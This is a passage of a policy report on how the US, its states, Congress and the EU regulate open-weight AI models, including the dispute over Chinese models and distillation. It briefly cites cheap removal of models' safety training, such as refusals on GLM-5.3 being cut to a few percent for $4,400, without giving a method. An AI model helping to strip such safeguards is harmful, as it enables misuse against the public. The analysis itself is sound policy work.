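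The exemption may not be permanent. On 4 August, officials reportedly told the companies that they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). They don't appear to have announced a decision since. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had made one, because the White House reportedly decided to share the framework's text only with participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). On 9 September, a coalition was still asking Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

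On 29 September, Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. In early December the White House set deadlines for carrying them out. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

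Both deadlines apply to companies as a whole rather than to open weights specifically, so they cover Meta and Nvidia, but not Microsoft or any of the smaller American developers that publish models. An auditor might ask Meta how it decides whether to release weights, but the announced deadlines don't require Meta to test a model before releasing them. The January standards could still add that requirement.

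### Test before release, or after?

On safety grounds, the exemption seems to be the wrong way round. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, its developer can still fix or withdraw it, but once a model's weights are public, the testers can only warn people. A government that can test only one kind of model before release would do better to test open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

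The exemption was likely meant to help the United States compete with China, according to TechCentral.ie. Developers of open models worry about the cost of testing. A company that sells access to a model can spread that expense over its customers, while one that gives a model away may have few customers and little revenue. Fortune reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear safety frameworks will entrench closed models, particularly when a few dominant companies are in the room as officials present the frameworks. Open developers also have more to lose from a failed test, because they can't fall back on selling a restricted service.

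Closed firms also object to the exemption. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. He wants Congress to legislate a predictable process. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the conservative Manhattan Institute, also calls for legislation, but to give open-weight developers a safe harbour, meaning legal protection if they meet set conditions. It proposes this because Chinese laboratories have become the default source of open models.

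The NTIA's point that open models lag behind closed ones is a better defence of the exemption than competition or cost. Because of the lag, testing closed models gives officials a few months' notice of what open models will soon be able to do, though this helps only if someone acts on it. The tests also don't show how a particular open model will behave once someone has trained it to stop refusing requests.

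The cost of testing also looks manageable if the government does the work and limits it to the strongest models. British and American testers published their findings on Kimi K3 before its weights were due out. Most American firms able to publish a model near the frontier are among the world's richest companies. The difficult case is a small developer with a very capable model. Exempting such developers based on revenue would be a mistake, because a company's revenue has nothing to do with how much harm its model could do.

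The framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", in the words of a source quoted by Axios, and developers in China have little reason to care about that. Even if the framework covered open models, an American test before release would therefore delay only American open-weight models, unless Chinese developers chose to take part.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In August 2024, two years before the federal framework, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated both open and closed models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Two of its requirements alarmed people who publish weights.

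One requirement in the earliest version of the bill was that a developer be able to shut a covered model down completely. Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's machines, so this would have made open release of such a model close to impossible. Legislators then narrowed the requirement to models and copies that the developer controlled, which dealt with most of that objection.

SB 1047 kept its other requirement, that developers take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Derivatives included unmodified copies and versions that other people had fine-tuned. Responsibility passed to the person doing the fine-tuning only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Tristan Harris's team had removed the safety training from Llama 2 for $800, and the developer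 of a covered model would have remained responsible for a version like that.

Meta and other opponents thought it unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for what strangers do to its model. Supporters could reply that when removing safeguards is this cheap and this common, a careful developer should expect it, and that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The supporters have the better argument about what a developer should foresee. But since no safeguard yet built withstands a determined attacker, reasonable care with a model capable of mass casualties might well mean keeping the weights private, so the opponents were right that the bill could work as a ban on releasing the weights of such models. The bill would have had no effect on any open-weight model then available, since even Llama 3.1 405B was below the threshold.

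Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations but requires much less. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and doesn't hold developers responsible for derivatives of their models. It also covers open-weight models, because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify. Meta would have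 to publish the same kind of report for an open model above the threshold as for a closed one.

New York softened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have blocked an open release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, has no separate rules for open weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes these published frameworks as the basis of an emerging consensus on how to regulate frontier models.

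### Three bills in Congress

The federal bills now under discussion go further than state laws. In June 2026 members of Congress circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised that bill, and there are now two stronger bills alongside it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and note that none would now override stronger state laws.

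| Bill | Open-weight models covered | Who tests | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations (July text) | Licensed independent organisations, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models, with no exemption announced | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
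| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, with no exemption reported | Independent organisations | The government, by refusing approval |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of its wording from SB 53 and sorts developers into three groups. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a risk report before or when deploying it. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them at least every six months. A small company that publishes weights would therefore have little to do beyond writing the report and disclosing serious incidents, which addresses much of the concern about cost.

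The bill's definitions make no exception for open weights. The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new report if catastrophic risk must be reassessed. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it promised a full evaluation report later. If the bill had been law and the model had been above the threshold, Meta would have had to publish its risk assessments before or when it released the weights.

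But Muse Spark Open was probably below the threshold. It uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so the standard approximation for training compute gives the amount of text Meta would have needed to reach the line:

training tokens = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^14

That is about 400 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. Later rounds of training also count towards the total, but they would have had to be enormous to make up the difference. The calculation for GLM-5.2, which has 40 billion active parameters, gives almost the same result. A bill meant to cover the most dangerous models might therefore miss the strongest open-weight ones, and under the July text, officials can raise the threshold but not lower it.

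It also sets a rule on marginal risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a serious chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition leaves out information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Developers could therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to another company's open model. This would stop them from using each release to justify the next. However, for weapons, the definition counts only assistance that "is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from any downloadable model is public. The definition also does not cover the sexual imagery and fraud that open models have already been used for.

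The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order would work at any time for a closed model, but would work properly for an open one only before publication. The July text extends orders to modified versions of a model, but an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It could stop Meta from distributing a file, and perhaps stop a website from hosting it for Meta, but it wouldn't bind someone unconnected to Meta who had already downloaded the file.

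Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties and emergency powers but doesn't mention open weights.

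The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability could matter more to open-weight developers than the testing, because they can't monitor or stop downloaded copies. If the final text makes Meta liable for modified copies, it would revive the dispute over derivatives that surrounded SB 1047. Meta's legal risk would be much smaller if the text covered only the model as released.

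Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval, based on tests by independent organisations, before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already treats such models. It would, however, reverse the administration's policy on open weights, which its framework exempts.

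None of the three is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors will have to start again in the next one. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If open-weight models still trailed closed ones by the lag AISI measured in 2026, they would by then have matched closed models that don't exist yet.

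## How has Washington responded to Chinese open-weight models?

American testing rules can delay American releases, but they don't apply to the developers in China who now publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Officials in Washington have accused those developers of copying American models, tightened controls on the chips they need and begun to support American alternatives. They haven't stopped American companies from using the Chinese models.

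### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

Before 2025, the American debate over open-weight models was mostly about whether firms like Meta should publish their weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. If a Chinese company could publish a model that good, withholding Llama's weights would no longer prevent anyone from getting one.

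That April, the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek's website and app were a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. That concern doesn't apply to people who run R1's weights themselves. The committee wanted stricter export controls, but also for the government to prepare for those controls to fail.

The administration's Action Plan of July 2025 then treated open models as a contest that America should win. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes why that might be hard. Chinese developers publish their weights and charge little, which attracts users. Those users adapt the models, which helps improve them and attracts more users. The think tank CNAS (2026) argued in June that dependence on these models gives the Chinese government leverage and carries both its ideology and the models' security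 flaws into foreign systems, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made a response to Chinese models urgent, and officials considered restricting their use. Neither Dario Amodei nor the signatories of the industry letter wanted a ban, though they disagreed about much else. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary republished by ChinaTechNews, makes the practical objection that a ban would mainly put American researchers at a disadvantage, because developers everywhere else would go on using the models.

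### What the House committees found

In April 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They wrote first to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and in July added the delivery company DoorDash. The three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also read internal evaluation records, received classified briefings and held closed-door meetings with agencies, industry and academics, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

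The committees published their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November, with a classified annex. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main details about the companies:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
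- DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one, which is part of a larger system, might take six months.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had not paid any Chinese developer. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. In the parts of the report it examined, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken the law.

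The table sets out the committees' five findings and the evidence for them.

| Finding | Main evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but the use is hard to track | Chinese models' 41% share of a year's downloads on the leading model-sharing site; the three companies | The download counts, yes; the companies' written answers and briefings, mostly not |
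| Price, flexibility and near-frontier performance attract users, and no American open model competes | The best American open-weight model came tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones | Largely |
| Much of China's progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and American firms sell it training data | A September advisory by three agencies; reported data sales of $500 million a year | The advisory is public, but the account records behind such claims aren't; the sales figure comes from Forbes, and the committees don't present it as confirmed |
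| China publishes weights deliberately, to make other countries dependent | State policy, subsidies and stricter new licences for large users | The policies and licences, yes; possible limits on foreign access come from press reports |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them | Some models write less secure code when a prompt mentions sensitive politics; GLM-5.3's hacking ability | Largely, through outside research and government tests |

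The evidence for the first two findings is good, although we can't tell from three chosen companies how common the practice is. The fourth finding is harder to assess. China's State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about using cheap exports to bind foreign users. But Google and Meta also give models away to attract developers, so giving them away isn't by itself proof of a plan to create political dependence.

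In their fifth finding, the committees cite an estimate that someone could cut the share of harmful requests that GLM-5.3 refuses from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for $4,400. That is a serious weakness, but American open-weight models share it. The committees also found a Chinese military tender that called for DeepSeek. This shows that the army wants to use DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that Airbnb helps the army by using a different model.

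The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is fair in that Chinese models can be hard to trace, since a company can rename a model and build it into a product without telling customers. It is less convincing about how hard they are to remove, because DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models without touching any equipment.

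The committees make 12 recommendations. They propose keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains. The standard and the bill of materials would help a customer of Cursor regardless of how much risk China poses. The committees don't recommend a general ban on private companies using Chinese models.

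### The distillation dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, the White House alleged industrial-scale distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He said the company had used an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he also said Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar Chinese firms from buying, and had used others in Thailand.

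The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

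According to the agencies, Chinese developers get around regional restrictions by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", or through services that hide who the customer is. The developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among staff. If a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. They collect the models' reasoning as well as their answers, and check whether a provider has started to alter its responses. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter responses to suspected distillers, look for unusual patterns of use, and share what they find. Altered responses could hurt an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects, and that customer might never find out why the answers were bad.

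Moonshot and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's accusations. DeepSeek said in 2025 that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though the web pages in its training data could have included some of their output. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the distillation claims and to Kimi K3's own technical innovations.

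The September advisory answers some of that criticism by naming models and methods, but some of its details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. R1 dates from January 2025, so most of the listed models can't have contributed to the version that caused the panic. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain some of them. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published under a licence that allows use for any purpose.

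These are probably drafting errors, and they don't show that the campaigns never happened. But outsiders can't inspect the account records that would show whether they did, so they have to trust that the agencies were careful.

The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement", but the volume they report doesn't prove this. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than the few billion the agencies report. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training, and Microsoft needed only 16 billion tokens to turn Phi-4 into a much better reasoning model. Distillation could therefore explain a good part of the Chinese models' skill at reasoning and programming, but not how their developers built the underlying models.

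US intelligence agencies claim that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the distilled data (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run of V3, not the earlier research.

Kratsios and the agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, but they object to covert access that breaks the providers' terms of use. An American company would struggle to enforce those terms against a developer in China that had used a reseller's account, which is one reason for the interest in sanctions.

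### Sanctions threatened and imposed

*H.R. 8283* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in April, targets foreign adversaries that extract key features of closed American models. The draft would have the government identify offenders in China and Russia, then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List or using the president's emergency economic powers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

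An American company needs a licence to export controlled goods or technology to a firm on the Entity List. By June, a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The administration doesn't appear to have sanctioned any of the six developers for distillation since then.

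The sanctions Washington did impose in November concerned chips. On 24 November the Commerce Department announced that it was adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes one as an Alibaba subsidiary and the others as affiliates of Megaspeed, which investigators suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't say that any had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

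### What the other tools can reach

Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but it wouldn't remove existing copies of R1. A listing does little to restrict published weights. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3. In July, Hugging Face had used another of the listed company's models, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack on Hugging Face's systems.

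Chip controls can slow the training of future models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned and meets certain conditions.

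A Bureau of Industry and Security rule addresses the kind of access that Kratsios had alleged in Thailand. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. The rule can't affect models that Chinese developers have already trained, and those developers may be able to use distillation to make up for some of the computing power they lose.

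Export law can also cover model weights, but only while somebody controls access to them. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for any foreign person's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, but it could switch the models off, which no company could do with a downloaded model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

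American export regulations also generally exclude published technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Export law governs what leaves the United States, so it does not restrict Chinese weights coming in from abroad.

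The government could instead restrict who uses or hosts Chinese models. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered requiring American companies that host them to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered restrictions under its rules for technology supply chains. Either measure would affect companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which host Chinese models, but not copies on people's own computers.

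A procurement ban like the one the House chairmen propose would be easier to enforce, because federal contractors who broke it could lose their contracts. It makes sense for systems where hidden flaws could do serious damage, but it would do nothing about misuse, because procurement rules don't bind criminals.

### Paying for American alternatives

None of these measures gives Airbnb a reason to prefer an American model. The committees therefore examined whether American companies must choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

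The Energy Department has launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models. In September Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports.

Hedlin wants the government to go much further. His main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet. The government would set criteria for performance and safety, and pay American developers only once they had published models that met them. It would take no shares in the companies. Some open-weight developers have struggled to raise money because investors see less profit in a free model, and a guaranteed payment could help them. Hedlin thinks the commitment would have to be worth tens of billions of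 dollars.

He also wants federal agencies that need customised models to prefer secure American open-weight ones. He suggests that closed developers sell other American companies the right to distil their models, the practice at the centre of the dispute with China.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade that relies less on public money. The leading closed developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. They would get it in exchange for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Regular releases would let companies plan ahead, which they can't do when Meta changes its policy on openness every year or so. But the trade might undermine the effort to prevent distillation, because Chinese developers could distil the published models without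 using fake accounts.

The main objection to all these plans is that an American open-weight model is just as available to criminals and foreign armies as a Chinese one. Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT on Llama 2, and a subsidised model would be a much better starting point. The Chinese models would also remain available, so attackers would have more models to choose from.

Hedlin accepts that open weights carry risks, but argues that Chinese models will spread anyway and that American developers are better placed to invent and share safeguards. He also thinks China would take a proposal for joint safety rules more seriously if the United States had powerful open-weight models of its own that the rules would cover.

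That is a good argument for funding research on safeguards and for matching models that are already public, but a much weaker one for paying developers to publish something more capable. A publicly funded American model would give attackers little they don't already have if it did no more than GLM-5.3, but it would give them something new if it were clearly better at hacking. The government could avoid some of this risk by funding what businesses want from Chinese models, such as low prices and good customer support, rather than the highest scores on every test. This would be harder for programming, because a model good enough for Cursor's customers would probably also be good at hacking.

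## What does EU law ask of firms that publish weights?

The part of the EU's AI Act that covers open-weight models has applied since 2 August 2025 to any developer that supplies a model in the EU as part of its business, wherever the developer is based. Uploading a model to a site like Hugging Face counts as supplying it, and the duties fall on the developer, not the site. The Act therefore covers Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba as well as European developers such as Mistral.

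### Duties that openness removes

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets them. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

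The table follows the list of duties in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Most models | Free and open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | yes | no | yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
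| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | no | no | yes |

The exemption exists partly because open models help research and the European economy. Lawmakers also reasoned that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so developers must still provide a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The policy has to cover publishers who have reserved their rights against text and data mining. Muse Glimmer's one-sentence description of its training data would not be enough for the summary.

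### The conditions for the exemption

A developer gets the exemption only if it meets the Commission's conditions on the licence, payment and published information.

| Condition | Compatible with the exemption | Rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Requiring credit or the same terms for modified versions; proportionate safety restrictions; fair identity checks | Research-only use; a ban on redistribution; an extra licence above a certain number of users |
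| Payment | Optional paid support or a premium version | Charging businesses or large users; paid support that the model can't work without; collecting personal data for anything but security |
| Published information | Weights, architecture, capabilities, limitations, and what people need to build the model into a product | Leaving any of these out |

This is a looser standard than the Open Source Initiative's, which also requires the training code and forbids restrictions on dangerous uses.

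The payment condition is the hardest to defend. A company that publishes its weights but charges its largest users discloses as much as one that charges nobody, so the argument about transparency applies equally to both. The best defence of the condition is that a company with paying customers can afford to prepare the required documentation.

### When the exemption ends

A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of open models with systemic risk lose the whole exemption, because publishing a model's weights doesn't show that anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities.

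The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which usually means before the main training run. It can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to provide the evidence. It can't use safeguards to make this case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. That is a sensible rule for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

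The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This can address the problem Phi exposed, that small models keep getting more capable, but only if officials notice the model and agree on how to judge it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold this year but had given lower priority to further work on the systemic-risk criteria. The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the threshold since.

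Some of the extra duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, drops its security measures once a model's weights are public, because anyone can then download them without having to steal them. The developer must still keep reducing risks throughout the model's life, although it can no longer change other people's copies.

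### Phi, Llama and an Apache-licensed giant

For Phi-4, Microsoft needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. Training the model took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to make it a general-purpose model but far below the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines also count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, but that is very unlikely to push the total over the threshold. They exclude the computation used to train the teacher model. The MIT licence meets the Commission's conditions for the open-source exemption, and paying Microsoft to host the model is optional.

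The deadline for these is 2 August 2027, because Phi-4 came out before the rules applied. The deadline is less clear for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which Microsoft built from Phi-4 and released in March 2026. The guidelines treat everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so Microsoft could argue that the new version inherits the 2027 deadline. OpenAI cannot make this argument for gpt-oss, which it released three days after the rules began to apply.

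Llama 4 doesn't qualify for the exemption. The guidelines list a limit on monthly users as an example of a disqualifying term, and Meta sets one at 700 million. Meta's ban on military use might have counted as a safety restriction, but such restrictions must be non-discriminatory, and Meta has made exceptions for the United States and its allies. Meta must therefore meet all the ordinary duties, also by August 2027.

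It is harder to say whether Llama 4 has systemic risk. Both released versions fall below 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula, but Meta trained them partly on the outputs of the much larger Behemoth. The guidelines don't make clear whether the computation Behemoth used to produce those outputs counts toward the total, as computation used to generate synthetic data does.

For the last case, suppose Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B under Apache 2.0. The licence would meet every condition, but the model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so all the duties in the table would still apply to Meta. It could ask the Commission to lift the systemic-risk label. That request would have been hopeless in 2024, when the model was near the frontier, but it would have a good chance now, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification.

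The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. A model like GLM-5.2, with 40 billion active parameters, would reach it after about 42 trillion training tokens, not far above the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. European law could therefore cover some of the strongest open-weight models that fall below the American threshold.

### Changing someone else's model

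A company that fine-tunes a published model usually takes on no duties as a model provider. The European Commission treats it as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, and suggests a test:

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

For Phi-4, the threshold is about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. An outside company repeating the extra training that produced Phi-4-reasoning-plus would use far less compute than that. If a company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

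A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must also do the testing and incident reporting. The Commission acknowledges that few companies are likely to be in this position yet. A company like Anysphere, which built its flagship programming model on Moonshot's weights, would need to calculate whether it had crossed the threshold.

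The test works well for a hospital adapting a model to its own records, but badly as a control on misuse. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computation, so the person who does it never becomes a provider. The original developer remains responsible for anticipating that step. According to the guidelines, this developer "cannot reasonably foresee" the effects of very large modifications. This suggests that the Commission expects it to foresee the effects of small ones, although the guidelines don't state this explicitly. California's lawmakers argued at length over the same question.

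### Meta refuses to sign

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Meta announced on 18 July that it wouldn't sign the code (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

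Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Nvidia and the large Chinese developers weren't on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. It has to show compliance in some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and it can expect more requests for information. Signatories have a simpler way to show compliance, and the Commission may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The decision mattered more for Meta than it would have for a firm that published only small models under permissive licences, because such a firm would need little of the code beyond the copyright chapter.

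Meta had already withheld some of its models from the EU. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its multimodal models there because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main concern at the time was data-protection law, not the AI Act. The licence terms for Llama 3.2's image-reading models then gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4, and it applied to both released versions because both handle images.

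Llama 4 probably falls under the Act despite this exclusion. A developer can avoid responsibility for products that other companies bring to the EU if it has excluded use there "in a clear and unequivocal way". But Meta's terms let Europeans use products that contain Llama 4, so an American company could build one and sell it in France. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence has no such exclusion. Muse Spark Open's commercial limits would probably disqualify it from the open-source exemption, whether or not its training crossed the threshold.

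### Enforcement since August 2026

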